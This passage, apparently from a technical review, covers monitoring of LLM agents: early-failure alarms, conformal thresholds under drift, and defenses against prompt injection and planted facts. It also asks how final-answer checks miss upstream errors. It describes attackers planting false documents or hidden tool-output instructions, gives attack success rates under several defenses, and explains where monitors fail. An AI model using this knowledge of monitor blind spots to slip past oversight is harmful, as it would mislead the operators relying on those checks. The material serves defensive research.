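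Because these monitors learn from outcomes, they can miss bad steps in runs that end well. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs from τ²-bench against five rules and found that 21 broke at least one, for example by changing an order whose status no longer allowed it. The whole-run definition would count those runs as failures, but the training data labeled such runs as successes.

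Signs of failure may also appear late. Baidya and colleagues had three language models reread failed runs and conversations and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. Wang and colleagues found that the median causal error came 18% of the way through their failed runs. The tasks differ, but both findings could be true if early errors often look harmless until their consequences appear. In research tasks on the web, early confidence also predicts little about the final answer.

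The usual training method labels every partial run with the final outcome, even though many turns contain no sign of failure. Baidya and colleagues add a component that learns how much each turn contributes to the outcome. On customer-support conversations, this raised the best accuracy from 70% to 81%. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by calling software tools, the best accuracy rose only from 75% to 77%. A separate policy decides when to raise the alarm, and the operator can make it favor speed or accuracy without retraining.

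Internal activations can predict failure sooner. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, Ruan and colleagues' probe predicted the failures of Qwen2.5-7B with an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. Across their tests, scores based on observable behavior were barely better than guessing after one round. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by the third round. These figures compare runs on different tasks, so the probes may partly be recognizing hard tasks. Recognizing hard tasks can still save computation, but it doesn't help find the step that went wrong.

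Ruan and colleagues place a check at each of the first six rounds and search 46,656 combinations of limits for the one that saves the most computation while keeping enough successful runs. The search can favor a combination that looks safe by chance, so for a formal guarantee they fix the chosen combination and test it on separate runs. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that 90% of successful runs are kept requires at least 29 successes in that test, as in the E-valuator example. The minimum rises to 149 for 98% and 299 for 99%. These minimums apply even if the checks stop none of the test runs.

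### When stopping early saves money

Stopping a failing run saves money, but the monitor costs something and false alarms destroy results the operator wanted. Liang and colleagues combine these effects:

$$\frac{\text{cost per success with the alarm}}{\text{cost per success without it}} = \frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

The alarm reduces the cost per success only if $g > m + r$, where $g$ is the share of the agent's running cost that the alarm saves, $m$ is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running cost, and $r$ is the false alarm rate.

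An accurate monitor can still cost more than it saves. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate monitor of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.56 for StopLoss. Opus saved 16.0% of the running cost, but its checks cost 44.9%, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%. StopLoss was almost free to run, but it stopped none of the failing runs in that test and so saved nothing.

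When GPT-5.6 Luna was the agent on the same benchmark, StopLoss lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. It stopped 1.0% of successful runs and only 5.0% of failing ones. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks, the same threshold stopped 27.8% of successful runs. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs contributed, because the score has more chances to cross the threshold. The cost per solved task still fell by 24.2%, but the agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144.

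The formula also gives smaller savings for the other methods once lost successes are counted. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the correct answers while using 84% of the tokens. Even if the verifier were free, the cost per correct answer would fall by only about 2%, and stopping runs at random before they start would do almost as well. Ruan and colleagues' best result, a 60.2% saving with about 10% of successes lost, would cut the cost per success by about 56% before monitoring costs. *Learn then Bet* (2026), which trains its monitor to account for false alarms and missed failures, saved 34.5% of tokens on a coding benchmark with a false alarm rate of 13.6%, which would cut the cost per success by about 24%.

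### Recognizing a failure late or predicting it

An evaluation can make a monitor appear to predict failures when it only recognizes them once they have begun. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, separate three tasks: classifying a finished response, detecting a failure that has begun, and warning before it begins. They studied responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. This failure has a clear starting point, which a language model marked and people checked.

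One rule tested in the study flags only the last token of a response that reaches the length limit. Its AUROC was above 0.998 for all three models, because every response stuck repeating itself reaches the limit and few others do. But the rule can't give an early warning, since the repetition has used up all the remaining space by then.

The researchers also trained probes to raise an alarm before the repetition starts. They set each threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would cause a false alarm, then measured when the first alarm came.

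| Model | AUROC | Stuck responses flagged | First alarm before the repetition | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The Llama and Mistral probes have nearly identical AUROCs, but the Mistral probe mostly flags responses that are already stuck. On prompts from new sources, both probes still flagged almost every stuck response, but the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. A probe chosen for its AUROC can therefore be one that rarely raises an alarm in time.

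Agent monitors can have the same problem. In Huang and colleagues' tests, two simpler monitors caught 81% to 100% of failing runs on three benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the runs ended. Tests of agent monitors should therefore fix the alarm threshold in advance and report when the first alarm comes.

An alarm can come long before the end of a run and still come after the error. If an agent opens the wrong report at step 1 of 20, an alarm at step 13 can save seven steps of computation, but it comes twelve steps after the mistake. PrefixGuard, like most monitors trained only on outcomes, measures its lead from the end of the run. To find out whether a monitor can prevent errors, the operator needs some past runs with the first error marked.

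## What happens to these rules when documents, tools or attackers change?

In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.30 accepted about 80% of runs. Of those, 9.4% failed, so accepted failures made up 7.5% of all runs, within the 8% target. Suppose the operator then adds ten years of old annual reports to the document collection. Old reports use nearly the same words as new ones, so the agent picks the wrong year more often while its risk scores barely change. The rule still accepts 80% of runs, but if 25% of those now fail, accepted failures make up 20% of all runs.

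A changed tool interface can make the rule stop runs that would have succeeded. For example, if an update makes the search tool return lower similarity scores for the same documents, every run looks riskier.

The changes that matter are hard to predict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports tests of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school science questions with a 10% limit on wrong answers. Rewording the prompt in a formal style left the error rate at 7.8%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 20.3% with the same threshold.

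A threshold can also fail when only the mix of questions changes. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% for an unchanged mix. The researchers defined "hard" using the same score that the rule used, which exaggerates the effect. When they used another model's scores to define difficulty, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

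Opoku and Banahene tested a small scripted agent that answered questions from public text passages. After they made retrieval and tool use harder, a whole-run rule that kept its old threshold accepted failures in 22.9% of runs, against a target of 8%.

### Weighting past runs by similarity

ToolChain-CRC responds to such changes by giving more weight to past runs that resemble the current one. It describes each run by a list of numbers, $z$, that summarizes the request, the evidence, the tool calls and the answer. Past run $i$ then gets the weight

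$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d(z_i, z_t)/h}}{\sum_k e^{-d(z_k, z_t)/h}}$$

where $z_t$ describes the current run or a recent group of runs, $d$ is the distance between two descriptions, and $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The method sets the threshold using the weighted share of accepted failures instead of a plain count.

Weighting leaves less data to rely on. The effective sample size estimates how much is left:

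$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose four past runs are at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the current one, and $h = 1$. Their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The weights add up to 1 and their squares add up to 0.48, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1/0.48, or about 2.1. The four runs carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones.

Opoku and Banahene treat a low effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, as a warning that the threshold is fragile. A high $n_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't necessarily mean the threshold is reliable, because the formula measures how evenly the weights are spread, not how similar the past runs are to the current one. If 199 past runs are all equally unlike the current run, they all get the same weight and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 199.

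### The drift bound

Opoku and Banahene also prove a bound for the case where the current runs differ from the weighted past runs. The operator first tightens the target by

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

where $m$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If the weighted share of accepted failures is at most $\alpha - \epsilon$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

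$$\text{accepted-failure rate} \le \alpha + L\,W_1$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the weighted past runs would have to move, on average, to match the current ones. $L$ limits how much the failure rate can change per unit of distance.

With 100 candidate thresholds, $\delta = 5\%$ and a target of 8%, the tightening alone prevents any threshold from qualifying until the effective sample size reaches 594. In the scripted-agent test, the effective sample size averaged about 321. At that size, and with the same $\delta$, the theorem allows at most three candidate thresholds. ToolChain-CRC still kept accepted failures to 5.5% in that test, but the theorem probably did not guarantee this result.

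The bound also assumes that similar runs carry similar risk. Suppose a financial data service updates its "operating costs" field to cover the latest twelve months instead of the fiscal year. The Harrow agent sends the same request, calls the same tool and gets a plausible number in the same format. If the run's description omits the period the figure covers, the new runs look identical to the old ones. $W_1$ is then zero and the bound adds nothing to the target, even if most of the new answers are wrong. The bound can also overstate the risk. If users start writing in another language, their runs may look very different even though their requests are no riskier.

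### What the audit found

The theorem's $L$ and $W_1$ are unknown in practice, so Opoku and Banahene estimate them. They replace $W_1$ with $\hat{D}$, the distance between the average descriptions of the current runs and the weighted past runs. For $L$, they take pairs of groups of 60 past runs and divide the difference in the groups' failure rates by the distance between the groups. Their estimate $\hat{L}$ is the 90th percentile of these ratios, 0.246. The drift margin is $\hat{L}\hat{D} + \epsilon$.

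In the audit, the median margin after the change was 0.675. Adding this to the 8% target gives a drift bound of 75.5% on the accepted-failure rate, the share of all runs that are accepted and fail. The measured rate was 0.3%, but the system sent 97.7% of runs to intervention, and about 13% of the runs it accepted failed. Because the system accepted only 2.3% of runs, the accepted-failure rate could not have exceeded 2.3%. This limit is far tighter than the drift bound and requires only a count of accepted runs, with no labels or theorem.

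The 75.5% isn't a firm limit either. A tenth of the measured slopes were steeper than $\hat{L}$, and all of them came from before the change. Opoku and Banahene don't claim exact control after a change and describe the margin as a warning score. It can serve as one because it rises as new runs become less like old ones. But it can't certify the 8% target, and it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones because it measures distance rather than new failures.

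Collecting more runs of the old kind would hardly reduce the margin. The average effective sample size was about 705, which makes $\epsilon$ about 0.07 with the settings used above. Nearly all of the margin would then come from the distance, which only newly labeled runs can reduce.

A high intervention rate can be appropriate when most runs fail. In the scripted-agent test, retrieval failed in 91.4% of runs after the change. If each of those counts as a failed run, at most 8.6% of runs succeeded. ToolChain-CRC accepted 13.6% of runs. About 8.1% of all runs were both accepted and successful, so the method stopped few successful runs.

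Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for how many interventions are unavoidable. If a share $\mu$ of runs fail and at most a share $\alpha$ of accepted runs may fail, the system must turn away at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of all runs, even with a perfect score. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs fail and the target is 8%. The best possible rule accepts all 700 successes and 60 failures, and turns away 240 runs. If a change doubles the failures to 600, it has to turn away about 565. An operator can calculate this from a small labeled sample before trying to recalibrate.

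### Recalibrating with new data

The most reliable remedy is to label new runs and set the threshold again. In the test with the step-by-step prompt, this lowered the error rate from 20.3% to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

The same paper measured how many new labels this takes by moving Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering many subjects, to the easier science questions. The old threshold was too strict for these, so the model answered only 29% of them.

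| New labeled questions | Share answered, new data only | Share answered, old and new data pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

The rule requires 95% confidence that at most 10% of answers are wrong. Reaching that confidence takes at least 29 labeled cases, as with E-valuator's alarm, so 25 new labels can't be enough. With 100 or more new labels, including the old data made the results worse overall.

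An operator can also try to prepare for a change. Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones, which pushed the claim filter's results below its target. When they put the same share of false claims in the calibration data, the filter met its target again, but many more answers came out empty. With only 10% false claims in the calibration data, the results stayed far below the target. To prepare this way, the operator therefore has to guess how bad the change will be.

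### Updating the threshold after every run

Instead of recalibrating from time to time, a system can adjust its threshold after each result. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested this on single responses from language models. Their method predicts an upper limit for the risk of each response, which the actual risk should exceed only 10% of the time. It then updates its working error level $\alpha_t$:

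$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the risk exceeded the limit (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a success). With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, each miss lowers the working level by 0.018, which makes the next limit more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.002. These changes cancel out at one miss for every nine successes.

This rule does not assume exchangeability. After 1,000 responses, the share of misses is within 4.6 percentage points of 10%, whatever the sequence of risks. But this is an average over time, so the system can miss often just after a change and offset those misses by being too cautious later.

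PromptShift-CRC also weights past prompts by similarity, but the online update made more difference in tests. On five simulated streams, a fixed limit held 33% of the time against a target of 90%, while every method with the update came within 2 percentage points of the target. Removing the update raised PromptShift-CRC's miss rate just after a change from 9.0% to 21.4%. A simpler method that kept the update but weighted all recent prompts equally had a miss rate of 8.8%. On real model outputs, the similarity weights again made little difference.

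These results weaken the case for similarity weighting in ToolChain-CRC, although nobody has repeated the comparison on agent runs. The main advantage Opoku and Banahene found in the full method was that an operator doesn't have to choose how far back to look.

Online updating seems to work better under gradual change than on a new kind of task. Kotte tested it on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. When the test data came later in the dataset's order than the calibration data, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings and online updating missed it in one. When the models moved to a different dataset, both missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Between 40% and 84% of the outputs on the new datasets were wrong, against a target of 10%, so even with a perfect score, between a third and four fifths of them would have to be rejected to meet the target.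 As printed, Kotte's update formula loosens the threshold after an error. This is presumably a misprint, but if the code does the same, the experiment isn't a fair test of online updating.

Khosravi and Huo ran a harsher test on 16 streams of medical and mathematics questions, arranged in the worst order they could construct. With online updating, the error rate among released answers exceeded the permitted level at some point in 15 of the streams. This happened in four streams with ordinary conformal risk control and in none with their own method, but their method released no answers in nine of the streams.

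All these updates need timely labels, which are hard to get for long agent runs. Kotte also proves that if only released answers are labeled and the data can change in any way, no method can both release answers and guarantee their error rate at every point. This is another reason to label some rejected runs.

### Why attackers are a different problem

An attacker who plants a document or hides an instruction in a tool's output chooses what the agent reads. Guarantees that assume exchangeability then give no protection, because the attacker can pick an input unlike anything in the calibration data. For example, an attacker might publish a page that gives a false 2025 cost figure for Harrow. If the page is relevant and well written, it will have high similarity to the question, and a support verifier will correctly find that it supports the false answer.

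An average guarantee can also hold while every attack succeeds. If attackers target 1% of runs and succeed every time, they add at most one percentage point to the accepted-failure rate. A system with an 8% target could still meet it and show no sign of a problem, even though every attacked user would get the attacker's answer.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on attacked cases alone, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how common attacks are. The guarantee still assumes that future attacks resemble those in the calibration data, and attackers have no reason to keep them similar.

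### Separating data from instructions

One defense is to limit what outside text can influence. An email the agent reads may reasonably affect the wording of the agent's reply, but it shouldn't determine who receives a payment. Rahman and colleagues sort the arguments of a tool call by role, such as recipient, password, command or ordinary content. They score each argument by how closely it matches untrusted text compared with the user's request, and set a separate threshold for each role.

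A single threshold for all tool arguments can hide failures in a rare type of argument. In one study's data, recipients and similar targets made up about 12% of arguments. If all the failures fell on these targets, a 1% limit on compromised arguments overall would still allow about 8% of the targets to be compromised.

The researchers tested several defenses on recorded runs of six models on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The table's rules for single arguments and whole calls are simplified versions of published systems.

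| Defense | Successful attacks | Harmless arguments blocked or changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% |
| One conformal threshold for all arguments | 6.0% | 16.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixed rule for each argument | 2.1% | 6.6% | 32.3% |
| Rule that blocks whole calls | 1.0% | 44.8% | 27.2% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 25.2% |

The role-based thresholds stopped every attack but interfered with nearly a third of harmless arguments. The fixed rule let through a few attacks and left the agent more useful, so some operators would reasonably prefer it. The task figures assume that the system replaces a suspicious value with a trusted one when it can. They come from replaying old runs, so they don't show how an agent would respond to the replacement.

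When conditions changed, the role-based thresholds kept compromised targets within a 2% limit more often than the fixed rule did. They met the limit in all eight tests with new attacks or models, while the fixed rule met it in 61% of them on average. The role-based thresholds also met it in all 24 tests with an unfamiliar set of tools. The limit isn't guaranteed under new conditions, because the thresholds were set using the old ones. Most of the benefit came from separating the roles, since separate thresholds for each role did just as well in the eight tests without the conformal correction.

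Rare roles are hard to certify. The six models together produced only about 91 password arguments, enough to support a limit of about 3% but not 1%. The guarantee covers only argument values, so it doesn't apply if an attacker gets the agent to choose the wrong tool or skip a step.

Safety judges can also check for hidden instructions. Mou and colleagues used feedback from TS-Guard to cut harmful tool calls by an average of 65% across their benchmarks.

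### Provenance and corroboration

Separating data from instructions does little against a planted fact. The false Harrow figure contains no instruction, and the agent is supposed to use figures from documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026) therefore treats planted text as a separate problem from prompt injection, and defenses against planted text depend more on where information comes from.

A similarity score doesn't measure a document's provenance, or origin. A filing on the SEC's website deserves more trust than an unknown page with the same wording. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses each document's search rank or reliability score to decide how often to sample it. Its guarantee against corrupted documents holds with high probability, but only if the reliability information is sound.

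Corroboration means checking whether other sources agree. If five sources all give the correct Harrow figure and an attacker can replace at most two, the majority answer stays correct. *PRA-RAG* applies a related idea to whole passages, combining them so that planted text can shift the meaning of the result only by a limited, calculable amount. It also requires the system to keep a minimum level of accuracy, because a system could otherwise stop all attacks by refusing every question.

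Both the majority vote and the agreement scores used for ordinary errors depend on the sources being independent. Three news sites that copied the false Harrow figure from the planted page would count as three votes for it, so the operator should trace each figure to its origin and count each origin once.

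## Which upstream errors does a final-answer check miss?

A check of only the final answer can miss an upstream error in two ways. First, the error may lead to a wrong answer that looks right. An agent that takes the planted Harrow figure from three copied news stories will write the same kind of fluent paragraph as one that reads the annual report. Second, the agent may give the right answer despite the error, for example by correctly guessing a figure it failed to find, and then even a perfect test of the answer can't detect the error.

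A better final-answer check can catch more wrong answers, but it still misses upstream errors in runs that end with a right answer. An operator who cares about those errors has to check the evidence or the steps as well.

### Visible and hidden failures

Opoku and Banahene separate the two cases with an identity. Let $A = 1$ if the rule accepts a run and 0 if it intervenes. As before, $V = 1$ means that the final answer is wrong, $U = 1$ means that there was an upstream error, and $F = 1$ means that the run failed under the whole-run definition. If the answer is wrong, the run has failed whatever happened upstream. If the answer is right, the run has failed only if there was an upstream error. In symbols, $F = V + (1-V)U$. Multiplying by $A$ and averaging over all runs gives

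$$\mathbb{E}[AF] = \mathbb{E}[AV] + \mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U]$$

The left side is the accepted-failure rate. The term $\mathbb{E}[AV]$ is the share of runs that the rule accepts with a wrong answer (visible failures), and $\mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U]$ is the share it accepts with a right answer and an upstream error (hidden failures). A failure is "visible" only in the sense that a reference answer would reveal it, and the score available during the run may not detect it.

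Suppose a rule accepts 800 of 1,000 runs. Of the accepted runs, 40 have a wrong answer and another 100 have a right answer but a failed upstream step. If the target is for accepted failures to be at most 8% of all runs, an operator who labels runs by their final answers counts 40 failures (4%), so the rule looks safe and the operator might even loosen the threshold. An operator who labels whole runs counts 140 failures (14% of all runs, or 17.5% of accepted runs) and has to make the threshold stricter.

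Opoku and Banahene conclude that the score has to cover retrieval and tool use if the target does. The guarantee itself doesn't require this, because a final-answer score calibrated on whole-run labels would still meet the 8% target for exchangeable runs. But it would lead to more interventions. If the score doesn't separate the 140 failures from the 660 sound runs, the operator has to cut the accepted runs from 800 to about 450, which excludes nearly 290 sound ones. With a score that can detect a failed search, the operator would exclude far fewer.

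### How large the hidden part is

Hidden failures can't outnumber the runs that reach a right answer despite an upstream error, and on some tasks such runs are rare. In Adeniji and colleagues' molecular-energy experiment, agents whose first lookup was wrong gave a right answer at most 4% of the time. So even if every first lookup were wrong and the operator accepted every run, hidden failures would make up at most 4% of runs.

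Customer service is very different. When Cao and colleagues regraded runs from τ-bench with added requirements, the success rate fell by the share of all runs that reached the right outcome but broke one of those requirements. If an operator accepted every run, this would be the share with errors that a final-answer check misses. It ranged from 16% for GPT-5 on the airline tasks, where success fell from 60% to 44%, to 52% for Mistral-Large-3 on the retail tasks.

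On the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was taking actions that the policy forbade, while Mistral-Large-3's was reporting false data, such as a miscalculated refund or invented flight details. Some of these errors are in messages to the customer, so a final check that read the messages alongside the policy and the tool outputs could catch them. The figures are therefore a fair measure of what a check on the database alone misses, but they overstate what a thorough final check would have to miss.

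*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer errors that a final check would miss in 225 runs of agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. Human reviewers labeled each run for hallucinations, meaning any thought or action that the evidence, the task or the agent's role didn't justify. The benchmark also set several flags at the end of each run. Among runs flagged as completing the task, only 2.3% contained a hallucination at any step, compared with 90.0% of the rest. The flag for accurate data retrieval was less informative, with hallucinations in 43.0% of the runs that had it and 89.6% of those that didn't.

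In that experiment, a verdict on the outcome predicted errors anywhere in the run better than a verdict on retrieval did. Part of this link is true by definition, because claiming to have finished a step that never happened counts as a hallucination. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with customer service. A customer service agent can skip an identity check and still leave the right balance in a database, but an agent can seldom describe a sensor's readings correctly without retrieving them.

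In a long research report, a true claim can also cite the wrong source. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims of six research agents against the documents that the agents had retrieved. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in those documents. A further 7% to 21% cited a document that didn't support them, although another retrieved document did. Comparing the report with a reference answer would not reveal a wrong citation. The study used 100 tasks chosen because they tend to provoke hallucinations, so the rates on ordinary requests should be lower.

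The same research suggests that many upstream errors don't lead to later ones. At most 1.8% of the agents' planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. In two of the systems, Google's and OpenAI's, more than 57% of the errors that did lead to others came in the first third of the run.

Kraishan's fault-injection experiment also found limited effects on the outcome. Two runs of the same task with no injected fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. Of the injected faults, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that level, to 39.9%. Either the other faults often made no difference, or the agents' ordinary variation was large enough to hide their effects.

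### Final-answer rules against whole-run rules

Opoku and Banahene compared accept rules in tests that made retrieval or tool use harder partway through. They used simulated runs, or a scripted agent that searched passages from SQuAD, a public set of reading-comprehension questions, rather than production language models. The table shows the accepted-failure rate after the change, against a target of 8%.

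| Test | Final answer only | Prompt or retrieval only | Whole run, fixed threshold | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of search, tool and answer | 10.4% | Not tested | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Simulated question answering with tools | 10.4% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Retrieval of SQuAD passages | 31.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scripted question answering on SQuAD | 12.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
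| "Live" scripted agent with a counting tool | 35.5% | 14.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

The final-answer rule missed the target every time. In most tests, nearly all of the improvement came from scoring other steps as well as the answer, and ToolChain-CRC's similarity weighting added little. But scoring more steps wasn't always better. In the live test, a rule that scored only the prompt and retrieval beat the fixed whole-run rule.

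The simulations can't show how common the problem is, because their designers decide how often each step fails and how well each score detects the failure. In the scripted question-answering test, Opoku and Banahene deliberately made unsupported answers look confident, which is the case where a final-answer score fails. This test also produced the best result for whole-run scoring. The fixed whole-run rule accepted far fewer failures than the final-answer rule and intervened slightly less often (55.0% of tasks against 58.8%). In the simulated chain, the whole-run rule intervened more often than the final-answer rule (64.3% of runs against 56.8%).

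Whole-run scoring kept its advantage across 20 random seeds and across targets from 2% to 15%, but the size of that advantage is less certain. With an 8% target on versions of the same simulated question-answering test, the final-answer rule accepted failures in 10.4% of runs in the main experiment, 11.1% in a test of the method's components and 20.6% in the test of different targets.

The table is also unfair to the final-answer rule, because it counts whole-run failures and the rule is meant to limit wrong final answers. If a quarter of the rule's 10.4% failure rate in the two simulations came from hidden failures, the rule would have met the target it was calibrated for. Opoku and Banahene don't report how many failures were hidden.

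### What went wrong in the live test

The live test has enough detail to work out which upstream errors a final-answer check misses. Its agent chooses a route for each request, retrieves a passage, sometimes calls a counting tool, and checks whether the passage supports the answer. In the harder second half of the test, the final-answer rule intervened on 56.4% of tasks and ToolChain-CRC on 86.4%.

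| Share of all runs | Final-answer rule | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 43.6% | 13.6% |
| Accepted and failed | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| Accepted and succeeded | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| **Failures as a share of accepted runs** | **81%** | **40%** |

Four in five answers given under the final-answer rule came from failed runs, compared with two in five under ToolChain-CRC.

The published rates must be shares of all runs, as the table assumes. If the 5.5% were a share of accepted runs, ToolChain-CRC's accepted successes would make up 12.9% of all runs. That is impossible, because retrieval failed in 91.4% of all runs.

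ToolChain-CRC intervened on another 30% of tasks, and the net effect was to remove failures, because both rules accepted the same share of successful runs. If the final-answer rule had instead rejected more runs at random until it accepted only 13.6%, its accepted-failure rate would have been about 11%, and only 2.5% of all runs would have been both accepted and successful.

But hidden failures explain very little of the difference. The final answer was wrong in 90.2% of tasks and right in 9.8%. At least 8.1% of runs succeeded completely, so at most 1.7% had a right answer and an upstream error. At least 33.8 of the final-answer rule's 35.5 percentage points therefore came from wrong answers. After the change, the rule's score no longer detected wrong answers, so the rule missed its own target as well as the one Opoku and Banahene judged it on.

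This is another reason to score steps, separate from the one in the identity. An operator who cares only about final answers may still want to score the search, because a failed search can be easier to recognize than the wrong answer it leads to.

### How a wrong figure becomes harder to recognize

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this effect with real language models in a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from SEC filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

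In the paper's opening example, the researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent.

To measure how often such errors escape notice, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output for 140 questions. They changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o, given no source, then checked each stage for suspicious claims, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

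| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found with reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst turns the figures into calculations. The same would happen in the Harrow run, where the final paragraph gives a 12.5% rise but neither of the dollar amounts used to calculate it. A checker can compare $463.5 million with the cost table directly, but it has to find both amounts and repeat the calculation to check the 12.5%.

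Some of the decline probably occurs because the writer leaves out planted figures, which the judge then can't find. In a later experiment, even without any checks, the planted figures were still present in 92.2% of cases after the analyst and 65.9% after the writer. However, a percentage calculated from a wrong figure can remain in the report after the figure itself is gone.

Stronger judges found more errors, but none found them all. On the researcher's raw figures, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All four judges in this comparison detected wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, presumably because a cost that is 20% too high still looks plausible for a large company. Newer models may do better, but without a source, any judge has to rely on plausibility or on facts about the company from its training data.

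### Checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar then ran the chain with no checks, with a check on the finished report, and with a check at each of the three handoffs between agents. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted figures survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with the end check and 16.2% with the handoff checks. The share of reports free of planted errors rose from 20.0% with the end check to 68.6% with the handoff checks.

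The experiment doesn't isolate the timing of a check, so it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that timing matters more than whether there is a check. The end check could flag an error but couldn't correct it or reject the report, so it couldn't lower the error survival rate. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check must be due to chance. The handoff checks marked wrong values and passed corrections to the next agent, so most of the gap between 58.4% and 16.2% may come from their ability to correct errors.

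A fairer comparison would let the end check reject a report, which would probably shrink the gap. With reference values, the program in the earlier experiment found 67.1% of planted errors in the finished report, while the handoff checks together caught 76.9%. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different agents and slightly different matching rules.

The handoff checks also compared each number with a reference value. Operators rarely have one, because they use the agent to look up figures such as Harrow's costs. In practice, a handoff check would have to use the retrieved page instead. It could catch a figure that the agent copied wrongly, but not one that was already wrong or out of date on the page. Singh and Pawar also planted every error just before the first handoff, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes that begin later, such as the analyst dividing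 by the wrong year's figure.

The average quality score was also lower with the handoff checks, at 3.93 out of 5, than with the end check, at 4.44. In about a third of the cases the handoff checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong value without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report. It is unclear how much the corrections lowered quality, partly because the score measures only internal consistency, not accuracy. Reports with no check also scored 4.16, which is 0.28 points below those with the end check, although an end check that changes nothing should not affect quality. The drop from 4.16 to 3.93 is no larger than that unexplained difference.

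### Why three checks were hardly better than one

The first handoff check caught 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. If the checks were independent, 10.6% of the errors would be expected to pass all three (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893), but 23.1% did.

The first check missed 85 of the 346 errors, and the other two together caught only 5 of those 85. If the checks' misses were independent, the other two would have caught about 48. All three checks matched numbers in the same way, so a figure in a format that one check couldn't match was likely to get past the others. Correlation between steps also makes a noisy-or unreliable, and here it makes a series of checks look safer than it is.

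Singh and Pawar compare the 10.6% with the 16.2% survival rate instead, which makes the formula look more accurate. But the survival rate doesn't measure how many planted figures pass the checks, because many drop out of the report without any check catching them.

They also conclude from the third check's low catch rate that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once the writer has put them into prose. The earlier experiment contradicts this, because the program with reference values still found 65.0% of errors in the writer's report. The third check probably caught so few because the earlier checks had already led agents to remove most of the wrong figures. An operator would therefore do better to put the first check right after retrieval and make any later check work differently, for example by recalculating a percentage instead of matching numbers again.

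### Evidence that agents ignore

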